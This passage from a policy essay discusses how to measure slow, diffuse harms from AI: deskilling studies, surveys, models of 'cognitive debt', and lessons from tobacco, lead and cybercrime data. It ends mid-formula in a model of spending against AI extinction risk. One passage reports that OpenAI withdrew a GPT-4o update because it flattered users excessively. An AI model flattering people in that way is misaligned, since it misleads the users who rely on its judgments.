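Comparisons between occupations can also mislead because workers move between them. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 young people. AI replaces ten in the first, and all ten find work in the second. Employment in the first is now 18 per cent lower than in the second, but total employment has not changed. If AI instead reduced hiring equally in both occupations, the comparison would miss the loss. An account of the harm should include the change in total employment and what displaced workers do instead, because that determines how much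 of the loss is a social cost.

### Learning and skills

Effects on education should be easier to measure, because researchers can give AI to some classes and withhold it from others, but few have done so. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, 2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

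*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with only their books and notes. In practice sessions, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI. In an exam where nobody had AI, they scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without it. Students who had received hints did about as well in the exam as those who had used only books and notes.

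An analyst who looked only at practice scores would have recorded a large benefit. The experiment also shows that the harm depends on the product's design, so a single figure for "AI in schools" isn't enough. But the experiment lasted only a few sessions and doesn't show whether the students later caught up.

Professionals can lose skills they already have. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system that points out bowel growths that may become cancerous. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

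If lost skill explains the whole difference, about six in every hundred patients examined without AI had a growth that doctors missed but would once have found, and those patients could not have known. But the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months. The drop is also not a net harm if the AI finds more growths than the doctors now miss.

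### Asking what people would pay for a product not to exist

All these methods require the analyst to choose a harm to look for. Another approach is to ask people how much they would pay for everyone to go without the product, and let them weigh its effects themselves.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured diffuse harm from social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), using more than a thousand American college students. They first asked how much each student would have to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of students across the university, including the respondent's own. On average, users would pay $28 for this to happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. The researchers told participants that their answers might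 have real consequences, which gave them a reason to be honest.

By the usual measure, TikTok was worth $59 to each user. But much of that value came from not being the only one left out, and the average user would have preferred that nobody had it. Researchers can also ask people who don't use a product whether they would prefer that nobody had it, while the usual measure excludes them.

Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate that AI is worth $97 billion to American users relies on the first kind of question. The second kind could give a very different answer. Suppose each student in a class of 100 would want $40 to give up AI for a month while the others kept it, but would pay $10 for the whole class to give it up. AI would then be worth $4,000 to the class by the first question and minus $1,000 by the second. The second question could also be put to people who have never used AI, such as an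 illustrator who competes with people who do.

Such a survey would be harder to run for AI than for TikTok. Researchers can credibly offer to pay a whole university to leave one app, but AI is also built into search engines and office software, and a student's rivals for a job may be at other universities or in other countries. People would therefore have to imagine a world without AI, and answers to hypothetical questions are less reliable. The method also captures only the effects people have noticed, so a doctor who doesn't know that her skills have faded would not account for that loss in her answer.

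### Models of slow harm

When a harm develops too slowly for anyone to have observed all of it, analysts have to extend the data with a model. The simplest kind is a dose-response curve, which relates the amount of exposure to the amount of harm. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how American agencies in the 1970s produced very different estimates of risk from the same studies of chemicals, partly because they made different assumptions about small doses.

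The same could happen with chatbots. Suppose researchers find that among ten million people who use a companion chatbot for four hours a day, 1 per cent, or 100,000 people, suffer some harm because of it. A billion others use it for six minutes a day, one-fortieth as long. If harm is proportional to time, 0.025 per cent of them, or another 250,000 people, are harmed too. If there is a safe level of use above six minutes a day, none of them are. The total is therefore either 350,000 or 100,000, depending on which curve is right, and researchers cannot tell which is right by studying only heavy users.

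*Cognitive Debt* goes further, with a purely theoretical model of how lost skills could build up across a society for years without showing. Each person has a stock of skill, k, and a stock of debt, b, which consists of work done with AI that the person could not check or redo alone. In each period, people choose a, the share of their thinking to hand to AI, and x, how much to practise without it. The two stocks then change as follows:

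next k = (1 − δ) × k + ℓ(1 − a) + ν × x

next b = (1 + r) × b + d(a) − ρ × x

Skill fades at the rate δ and grows with practice and with the thinking people still do for themselves, ℓ(1 − a). Debt grows at the rate r, because gaps in understanding make it harder to learn and to spot errors. It also grows with the thinking people hand over, d(a), and shrinks with practice. The paper's simulation sets δ at 4 per cent and r at 10 per cent. At those rates, with no practice, no learning and no new debt, the ratio of debt to skill would reach 2.6 times its starting value after seven periods.

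Debt has no direct effect on output while the AI works. When the AI fails or meets a task it cannot do, output falls in proportion to b. Productivity statistics could therefore look excellent until the AI fails.

The model's main result is that people grow more confident as the danger grows. They judge the chance of a failure by how often they have seen one, so each quiet period encourages them to hand over more to AI. The true chance of a crisis rises with society's ratio of debt to skill, and rises faster if everyone relies on the same few AI systems. After a failure, workers who still have to meet output targets may use more AI to patch the errors. The economist Hyman Minsky described a similar pattern in financial markets, where calm years encourage the borrowing that leads to a crash.

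Besides the loss of people who can check AI's work, the paper describes two other ways that one person's reliance on AI harms others. It makes a shared failure slightly more likely, and it raises the output that employers expect from everyone else. Bursztyn's question could detect the pressure from these higher expectations, since a worker might gladly give up AI if all her colleagues did.

Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. The author concedes that people who understood the process would not necessarily become more confident during quiet periods. The proof that debt keeps outgrowing skill leaves out practice, although practice reduces debt elsewhere in the model. The model also treats skill as a single quantity, so it cannot show a net gain for a programmer who forgets a programming language but gets better at designing software.

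The evidence the paper cites also doesn't show that using AI made people less able to solve problems alone. In a 2023 experiment, consultants who used AI on a problem beyond its abilities did worse than those without it. But they still had the AI at the time, so they may simply have trusted a wrong answer, which is a real but different harm.

The model predicts that the most skilled people lose the most skill, because they get more out of AI and so hand over more of their thinking. If AI instead helps beginners most, as it does in some jobs, the author expects beginners to lose skill faster. To check these predictions, researchers would have to test the same people without AI every year or so and record how much each used it in between.

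## Why estimates made after the fact have failed

All these methods depend on data, and people usually start collecting data on slow harms late. Early estimates of the damage from tobacco were far too low. Estimates of deaths from lead exposure in 2019 have differed by a factor of more than six, and estimates of yearly losses from cybercrime differ by far more.

### Tobacco

In 1900 the average American adult smoked about 54 cigarettes a year. Consumption peaked in 1963 at more than 4,300. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so its death rate among American men did not peak until about 1990, and the rate among women peaked later still.

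The first strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer came in 1950 from case-control studies, which start with people who are already ill and so don't have to wait for new cases. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked lung cancer patients in London hospitals about their smoking, and asked patients with other illnesses the same questions. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. Smoking was already so common that Doll and Hill had only these 29 non-smokers to compare with smokers, though they could also compare heavy smokers with light ones.

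These studies pointed to the cause but could not show how large the harm would become. About 18,000 Americans died of lung cancer in 1950. An analyst who attributed four-fifths of those deaths to smoking, and counted no others, would have estimated about 14,400 deaths a year. In 2014 the US Surgeon General estimated that smoking killed about 480,000 Americans a year. Some of the difference is because the population grew and people kept smoking. But lung cancer accounts for only about a quarter of the 480,000 deaths. Most of the rest are from heart disease, other lung diseases and other cancers, which few people in 1950 blamed on cigarettes.

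The analyst's figure for harm per cigarette would have been too low as well, because the deaths of 1950 came from cigarettes smoked in earlier decades, when sales were much smaller. If sales double every ten years and each death comes thirty years after the smoking that caused it, sales are now eight times what they were when that smoking took place. Dividing this year's deaths by this year's sales therefore gives an eighth of the true figure. The error is larger for a product that spreads as fast as AI. If use doubles every year and a harm takes five years to appear, the same calculation gives one thirty-second of the true figure.

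Following people for longer eventually corrected the estimates. Doll and Hill began tracking British doctors in 1951. In 1994, Doll and his colleagues reported from forty years of results that the first twenty had substantially underestimated the danger, and that smoking would kill about half of all regular smokers. In *50-Year Trends in Smoking-Related Mortality in the United States* (2013), Michael Thun and colleagues found that women who smoked in the early 1960s were 2.7 times as likely to die of lung cancer as women who had never smoked. For women who smoked in the 2000s, the figure was 25.7. Women in the earlier group had mostly started later in life and smoked less, so their relative risk reflected their smoking up to that point and was a poor guide to the effects of smoking for a lifetime.

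### Leaded petrol

American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1922 to stop engines knocking. The danger of large doses soon became obvious. At a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, 80 per cent of the affected workers had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, but production resumed after a brief pause.

Small doses took much longer to investigate. In the 1970s American health officials still set their level of concern at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, roughly the point at which children show physical symptoms (*Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* describes the change that followed). In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that apparently healthy children with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ tests. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing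 evidence of IQ loss at low exposure to that year, 57 years after the first leaded petrol. The American level for intervention is now 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

By the time of Needleman's study, there were hardly any unexposed children to compare with. A survey from 1976 to 1980 found more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 99.8 per cent of young American children, as *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports.

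The largest estimates of the damage appeared only in the 2020s, after almost every country had stopped using leaded petrol. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 each on average. No accurate national blood measurements exist from before 1976, so they inferred levels back to 1940 from sales of leaded petrol, using the relationship between those sales and children's blood lead from 1976 to 1993. They then converted blood lead levels to IQ losses using studies of children in several countries. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, at 5.9 points each on average.

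That total leaves out everyone born before 1940 and everyone who had died by 2015. McFarland and colleagues expect it to fall to 709 million by 2030, because the people with the most exposure are growing old and dying. Counting only living victims therefore gives a smaller total the later the count is made.

Deaths are harder to estimate than lost IQ. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana (2023) estimated that lead from all sources, including pipes and cookware as well as petrol, caused about 5.5 million deaths (range 2.3 million to 8.3 million) from heart and circulatory disease worldwide in 2019. They put the combined cost of these deaths and young children's lost IQ at $6 trillion, or 6.9 per cent of world output, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $9 trillion (MDedge's *Lead exposure still global health burden*).

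The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose estimates of causes of death are widely used, had put deaths from lead in the same year at 850,000. WYSO's *A new study says the global toll of lead exposure* (2023) reports that the institute counted only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure, while Larsen and Sánchez-Triana counted other routes, such as hardening of the arteries. Michael Brauer, who led the institute's work on lead, questioned their numbers. But the institute's estimate has since risen to 3.5 million deaths for 2023, according to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*. The new figure is based on lead in bone, which builds up over a lifetime, while lead in blood largely reflects recent exposure. Bone lead peaked in about 2001, long after blood lead had begun to fall.

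Both of the higher figures extend results from American adults to the rest of the world, including many countries where nobody has measured blood lead. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Public and occupational health risks related to lead exposure*, criticise an earlier estimate of this kind, which attributed 412,000 American deaths a year to lead. The blood samples behind it dated from 1988 to 1994, when people carried much more lead than they do now. Lead exposure also tends to go together with poverty and bad housing, so an analyst can easily blame lead for deaths that poverty or bad housing caused. Yu, Yang and colleagues calculate that the global estimates of the time implied only about 30,000 American deaths.

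They also object that the estimate compared people with a level of 1 microgram or less, which they consider unattainable. But *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension* reports that the average for American adults had fallen to 0.93 by 2017–2020. The same position paper does support their first point, citing an analysis in which American heart deaths attributable to lead fell from about 54,000 in 1999–2004 to about 7,500 in 2017–2020.

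One study followed new workers at lead plants, whose blood lead tripled within two years without a clear rise in blood pressure. The workers were in their late twenties on average, and over 40 per cent dropped out, so the study had little chance of detecting a disease that takes decades to develop.

Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* checks the estimate of 5.5 million deaths a year against natural experiments, in which something outside people's control changed their exposure to lead. There are only two for adults. One studied leaded petrol at car-racing tracks, and its results imply that the average blood lead in poorer countries doubles the risk of dying from heart disease. The model behind the 5.5 million assumes a rise of about 50 per cent, so the blog post calls the total "big, but not implausible". The check is weak because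 it multiplies the effect of a 0.1 microgram change in blood lead by fifty.

The American government acted on lead long before anyone had these totals. In 1985 the EPA estimated that a sharp cut in the lead content of petrol would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of $7.8 billion. About $5.9 billion of the benefit came from lower blood pressure in adults, the link that Yu and colleagues dispute. Without that $5.9 billion, the benefits were still about three times the cost. The EPA could make this estimate because the 1976 to 1980 survey happened to measure blood lead while the amount of lead in petrol was falling, and the two fell together.

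### Cybercrime

Published estimates of the damage from cybercrime run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, even though this damage should be easier to add up, since many victims learn within months what they lost. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates for GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. They had to derive 20 of them from other people's data.

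The highest estimate, $22.5 trillion, came from a 2018 model by the research organisation RAND. The model used data on about 900 incidents that were serious enough to enter a commercial database, and assumed that every business in a sector lost the same share of its revenue. Another RAND model added up everything attackers could destroy, including cornfields, without accounting for how likely an attack was. RAND had not set out to measure actual losses, but people cited the results as if it had.

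The GovAI researchers built their own estimate of about $500 billion a year from three parts.

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and public bodies | $726 per British business for its worst incident × 3 for other incidents × 1.4 million businesses × 1.8 to include the public sector × 32 for the world | About $200 billion |
| Individuals | $49 per American adult lost to six types of crime × 1.25 for inflation ÷ 0.30, the six crimes' share of all cybercrime against individuals × 267 million adults × 3.8 for the world | About $200 billion |
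| Prevention | Half of the roughly $200 billion that organisations spend on cybersecurity | About $100 billion |

Several of these numbers are guesses, including the 3 for other incidents and the half for prevention. The 0.30 matters most. It comes from 2019 complaints to the FBI, and the researchers report that it had fallen to 14 per cent by 2024 because other crimes, such as cryptocurrency scams, had grown. Using 14 per cent would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the total to about $740 billion, which is still within their 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

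Victims reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). That is about 4% of $500 billion, partly because the FBI's total covers mostly Americans and leaves out prevention and most repair costs. For example, the losses reported in more than 3,600 ransomware complaints totaled only $32.3 million, or about $9,000 each, according to Security Point Break (2026).

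The rest of the gap depends on how many victims complain. A former head of the FBI's complaint centre put the share at 10 to 12 per cent in 2016, though nobody seems to know how he arrived at it. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that the $16.6 billion in losses the FBI recorded in 2024 implies about $630 billion worldwide if victims report a tenth of their losses, but $70 billion if they report nine-tenths.

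Reported losses rose by 26 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Crime may have grown by that much, or the share of losses that victims report may have risen from 10 per cent to 12.6 per cent with no increase in crime.

This uncertainty could easily hide an effect of AI. If AI increased cybercrime by 20 per cent, it would add about $100 billion a year, which reaches the level at which some developers' safety policies have called for stronger safeguards. The GovAI researchers conclude that the data are too poor to show such an increase. That is true of the data they had, in which the figure for individuals rests on a single survey from 2020. But a survey repeated every year with the same questions and methods can show a change in crime, though not its cause, even if its estimate of the level is wrong.

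### The faults they share

The three records have several faults in common, and each has a likely counterpart in AI.

| Fault | In the older records | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long lag | Men's lung cancer deaths peaked about 27 years after cigarette consumption | Skills may fade over years |
| No measured starting point | No national blood lead data before 1976 | Few tests of what today's users could do before they had chatbots |
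| No unexposed group | Nearly every child had raised blood lead | Non-users read AI-written text and compete with users |
| Under-reporting | Perhaps one cybercrime victim in ten complains | People may not know that AI was involved |
| Changing product | New scams overtook the six crimes in the survey | Developers replace models within months |
| Missing defensive spending | FBI losses exclude security software | Schools and banks pay for extra checks |
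| Evidence held by the industry | Tobacco companies' internal research | Chat logs and private experiments |

It is too late to record a baseline for AI fraud. The FBI's 2025 report was the first in its complaint centre's 25 years to include a section on AI-related scams, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). By then, ChatGPT had been available for more than two years.

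Delayed harms are harder to measure when a product spreads quickly, because fewer unexposed people are left for comparison. About half of American adults never took up smoking, so researchers could still compare smokers with non-smokers when smokers began to die. For lead, researchers had to wait for a comparison group until children grew up without leaded petrol. Chatbots may reach nearly everyone before a slow harm appears, and no country is likely to phase them out, so researchers may have neither kind of comparison group.

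When a product keeps changing, its maker can answer any bad result by saying that the study concerns an old version. Sometimes that answer is correct. Cigarette companies introduced filters widely in the 1950s, and many smokers believed that filters made smoking safer. It took decades to establish that they had not. In 2014 the Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had raised smokers' risk of one type of lung cancer. A chatbot's next version could likewise be safer or more harmful, and a study of the previous version may not show which.

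Defensive spending can make a harm look smaller than it is. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs a bank's customers $100 million a year. The bank spends $40 million on extra checks, and the losses halve. Anyone who counts only losses sees the cost fall by $50 million, when it has fallen by $10 million. The omitted spending can be large. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021) put the total cost for 2019 at 3.5 billion Australian dollars, including 1.4 billion that people spent on prevention.

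### What companies know

The tobacco industry deliberately made estimates harder to obtain. In December 1953, executives of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research rather than attack the evidence on smoking directly (Kayser-Bril, 2026, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*).

Lawsuits later revealed what the companies had known. Minnesota's case against them ended in May 1998 with a settlement that opened some 35 million pages to the public. That November, a settlement with 46 other states required them to put documents online. The papers that came to light in these years included a 1953 survey of cancer research by Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds. Ten months before the Plaza meeting, he had concluded that the studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.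 In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. The heads of seven tobacco companies denied before Congress in 1994 that it was.

The documents added little to the count of deaths, which public researchers had already established. They mattered more for deciding which harms to count, because people who cannot easily quit have not simply chosen the risk.

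In another case, a lawsuit produced the health data. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont realised around 1961 that low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" used in raincoats and food packaging, seemed to enlarge rats' livers, but the company suppressed the evidence. Residents near a DuPont plant in West Virginia sued over their drinking water. The settlement paid for a health survey of about 69,000 people, and a panel of scientists approved by both sides found probable links to six diseases.

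Writers disagree about whether AI companies behave like tobacco companies. Kayser-Bril argues that they do the opposite, talking up future catastrophes to distract from present harms. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, also accepts that the comparison has limits, since some leading figures in AI openly discuss its risks. Neither writer can show what motivates these warnings, and some of the people who give them may simply be worried. But a company can discuss catastrophic risks openly and still withhold its data on dependence or distress. Hiscott points out that AI firms do much of the safety research and have become more secretive about the results. Outside researchers are not fully independent either. In a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, 88 per cent of the AI faculty had at some point worked for or received funding from large technology companies.

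Lawsuits may bring out some of this evidence. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

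The most useful evidence that could come out of these cases is the results of companies' own experiments, in which developers give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. In 2025 OpenAI tested an update to its model GPT-4o this way, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company released the update, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people excessively. Records of how those test users fared afterwards, if OpenAI kept them, could reveal more about harm than any survey of people who chose how much to use ChatGPT.

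This evidence may never become public. The commission has to keep much of what it collects confidential, judges can seal evidence, and companies can settle before trial. The tobacco papers became public because the states insisted on it. Lawyers also look for proof that a company knew of a danger, not for a representative sample of its users.

Such disclosures may take a long time to come. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay", in a passage that Hiscott quotes. He thought governments should act on what is reasonable in the circumstances.

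### Harms that did not appear

Green's rule does not guarantee good decisions, because some early warnings are wrong. In 1977 the American government proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Critics said the doses were unrealistic, and Congress required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that saccharin causes these tumours through a process specific to rats, and in 2000 the government took it off its list of suspected carcinogens.

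Mobile phones are a closer parallel to AI, because they also reached nearly everyone within a few years. Some studies linked heavy use to brain tumours. In 2012 Mark Little and colleagues calculated that if the risks in one Swedish study were right, the American rate of glioma, a type of brain tumour, should have been at least 40 per cent higher in 2008 than it was. The rate had barely changed since 1992. They could check this because cancer registries had been recording cases since before mobile phones became common, and such records can provide evidence against a suspected harm as well as for it.

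AI has already had an apparent false alarm. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller versions. People now use much better models for fraud and propaganda, so the worry was arguably early rather than mistaken.

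Estimates of the cost of preventing harm have also been wrong. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared regulators' forecasts with later studies for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

This finding is popular with supporters of regulation, but the forecasts of total cost were too high largely because the rules achieved less than regulators had expected. Some firms did not comply, and regulators had often misjudged what would have happened without the rule. The forecasts of benefits were therefore probably too high as well. For most of the rules, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as per tonne of pollution removed, were too low about as often as they were too high. But regulators consistently overestimated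 unit costs where a rule used a financial incentive and left firms to find the cheapest way to comply.

A developer's claim that a safeguard would be ruinously expensive therefore deserves some doubt, particularly if the developer is free to choose how to meet the requirement. A regulator's forecast of how much harm the safeguard would prevent deserves some doubt too.

### What to record before release

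Needleman could measure children's past exposure to lead because lead stays in teeth. Chatbot use leaves no such trace in the body, so the only detailed record of how people used chatbots in 2026 is in the developers' logs. If a developer deletes its logs, later researchers cannot recover that record.

Monthly totals would cover much of what a researcher needs, such as how many people of each age used each version, for how long and for what purpose, so developers would not need to keep every conversation. They should also record the date of every change to the model, and preserve retired models so that researchers can test in 2036 what people were using in 2026. Researchers cannot tell from totals whether the heaviest users later fell ill, so some users would have to agree to have their logs linked to their health records. Keeping intimate conversations for decades is also a risk, which is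 a good reason to do this only with volunteers.

Researchers also need a baseline. It is too late to measure what most people could do before chatbots existed, but some older data can help. In 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared, the OECD tested the reading, arithmetic and problem-solving of adults in 31 countries. Repeating those tests without AI, and asking people how much they use it, would show whether skills have fallen most among heavy users. Researchers can also collect a new baseline before people start using each new product. For example, a school system that plans to introduce an AI tutor next autumn can test its pupils this spring.

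A comparison group is easiest to create at release. A developer with a billion users could withhold a new companion feature from one user in a thousand, chosen at random, for a year. That group of a million would be large enough to detect a 2 per cent rise in a common illness, which takes 360,000 people, if enough of them agreed to answer questions about their health. Some would use a rival's version instead. If half did, the measured difference would halve and the study would need about four times as many people, which is more than a million. To measure harm to non-users, the developer would have to delay the feature in whole towns or regions.

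Governments could run the same survey of fraud victims every year, asking what they lost and what they spent on protection. Lukosiute and colleagues also suggest signs that don't require an estimate of total losses, such as AI-generated code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in whom fraud operations hire. A standing panel of experts would review these signs and judge whether AI had increased each type of crime. Criminals adopt AI for the same reasons as everyone else, so some of these signs would show that they use it without showing that they steal more.

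Someone other than the developer has to hold the records. Hiscott proposes research institutes independent of the industry, and rules that would make developers register their models, document risky behaviour and monitor effects on society. She argues that such rules are a light burden because they govern how companies develop models rather than what they may sell. The rules would still cost money, which would be harder on a small developer than on OpenAI, so a government could apply them only to models with many millions of users. The government would have to set the rules before release, since a developer that fears a lawsuit has little reason to collect evidence of harm voluntarily.

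## Putting a value on harms that have no price

Better records would show how many people a product hurt, but comparing those injuries with the cost of a safeguard also requires putting a monetary value on each one. Healthy lungs and a good memory have no market price, so economists look for choices in which people give up money to avoid a harm or accept money to bear it.

For deaths, the result is the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one death:

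Value of a statistical life = payment ÷ cut in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The Stanford economist Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million or more. Muller used such a figure for deaths from data-centre pollution. The figure applies only to small risks. It doesn't measure what a person would accept in return for certain death, since most people would refuse any sum.

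### Wage studies and surveys

Most American estimates come from wages. Suppose two warehouse jobs need the same skills, but each year one kills an extra worker in every 10,000 and pays $1,000 more. Workers in the more dangerous job accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk, which again gives $10 million. Real studies compare thousands of jobs and adjust for education, experience and industry.

The adjustment is never complete, because dangerous jobs are often also dirty or tiring, and part of the extra pay may be for that. Workers may also misjudge the danger. If the warehouse workers believe the extra risk is only 1 in 20,000, the value they put on a life is really $20 million. And people who take dangerous jobs may mind the risk less than others do, or have fewer alternatives.

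Surveys can cover harms that wages don't reflect, but the answers often vary little with the size of the harm. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to have been stating how much they cared about birds in general. A survey on "protecting democracy from AI" would probably have the same problem.

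The wording of the question also matters, because people demand far more to accept a harm than they would pay to avoid it. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (2002) that the ratio averaged about seven across 45 studies, and about three for ordinary goods. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand, and people dislike losing what they already have.

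Which question to ask depends on who is entitled to what. If residents are entitled to clean air, a data centre's owner should have to buy their consent, and the larger figure applies. Analysts usually use the smaller figure because the answers are more stable, but this implicitly assumes that residents have no such right.

Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the value of AI to Americans at $97 billion by asking what people would accept to give it up. Subtracting what people would pay to avoid AI's harms from that figure would understate the harms relative to the benefits, because people usually name larger sums when asked what they would accept than when asked what they would pay.

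### Healthy years and unequal incomes

Most illness doesn't kill, so health economists also count healthy life years. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness counts as less. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international comparison of illnesses, treats a year of moderate depression as a loss of about 0.4 healthy years. If a life worth $10 million has 40 years left, each healthy year is worth $250,000 and a year of moderate depression costs about $100,000.

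At that price, depression among the 1.4 million American adults whose cases might be attributable to daily AI use would amount to a loss of $140 billion a year. Multiplying by $100,000 doesn't test the assumption that AI caused the depression. Disability groups separately object that counting healthy life years gives less value to extending a disabled person's life than to extending anyone else's.

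Willingness to pay also depends on having money. Some governments allow for this with weights:

Weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^η

British government guidance sets η at 1.3. If the average income is $60,000, a dollar lost by someone on $30,000 counts as about $2.46, and a dollar gained by someone on $240,000 counts as about 16 cents. If an AI system moves $1,000 from the first person to the second, the net loss is zero without weighting and about $2,300 with it.

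Critics of weights say that taxes and benefits are a better way to help poor people, and that the choice of η can decide the result. Both points are fair, but governments often don't compensate the losers, and leaving out weights amounts to setting η to zero. Agencies already depart from an η of zero when they use one value of life for everyone, even though rich people would pay more for safety.

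### From deaths to elections

These methods suit some AI harms much better than others, and death and illness are the easiest to value. If bad advice from a medical chatbot added a 1 in a million yearly risk of death for 50 million users, it would kill about 50 people a year, at a cost of $500 million. The value of a statistical life fits this case because the risk is small and spread across many people. It fits less well when a child comes to harm through a companion chatbot. Wage studies cover adults who took a risk for pay, and surveys often find that parents would pay more to protect a child than to protect themselves.

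Lost money is already measured in dollars, but a harm like a fraud victim's shame has to be converted into them. Analysts often value lost time at about half the hourly wage. If 100 million adults each spend five minutes a week checking whether something is fake, the lost time is worth $6.5 billion a year at $15 an hour. This total assumes that a minute lost by each of sixty people matters as much as an hour lost by one, which may not be true. Someone may not notice a single wasted minute, but would notice if every website and phone call wasted one.

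Lost skill has a price in the labour market. Eric Hanushek and colleagues, in *Returns to Skills around the World* (2015), found that workers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy, roughly the gap between an average score and one in the top sixth, earned about 18 per cent more. At that rate, a drop of a tenth of a standard deviation would cost someone earning $60,000 about $1,100 a year.

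But wages measure what a skill is worth to employers now. If AI does arithmetic cheaply, employers will pay less for people who can do it, so losing the skill will seem to cost almost nothing at a time when few people can still catch AI's mistakes. Wages also leave out the skill's value to the patients and customers who depend on it. For the Polish doctors who found fewer bowel growths without AI, it would be better to estimate how many cancers they missed and put a price on those.

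People probably have no stable price for their privacy. In an experiment reported in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers gift cards. Some received a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous and could swap it for a $12 card that linked purchases to their names. About half kept the anonymous card. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one, and only about a tenth did. The share of shoppers who valued their privacy at more than $2 therefore depended on which card they held first. People who confide in a chatbot would find it even harder to price their privacy, because the harm depends on who reads the conversation years later.

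Damage to elections and shared knowledge is the hardest to value. One approach is to value what elections and shared knowledge produce. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. If losing democracy had the opposite effect, it would eventually cost the United States about $5 trillion a year at the economy's present size, and an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it would have an expected cost of $5 billion a year.

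Nobody knows whether AI-made propaganda raises that chance by 1 in 1,000, by 1 in a million or not at all. The calculation also values a vote only by what it adds to GDP, so it no longer measures what people are worried about and would show no loss if an efficient dictator replaced a democracy.

### The price of avoiding extinction

Jones used the value of a statistical life to estimate how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000). Spread over ten to twenty years, that is 6 to 12 per cent of GDP a year, before allowing for how much spending can reduce the risk. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during Covid-19, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3 per cent.

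His model sets consumption against safety. If the country spends a share s of its income on safety each year for T years, the remaining risk is:

Risk = δ × (1 − φ) + δ × φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)

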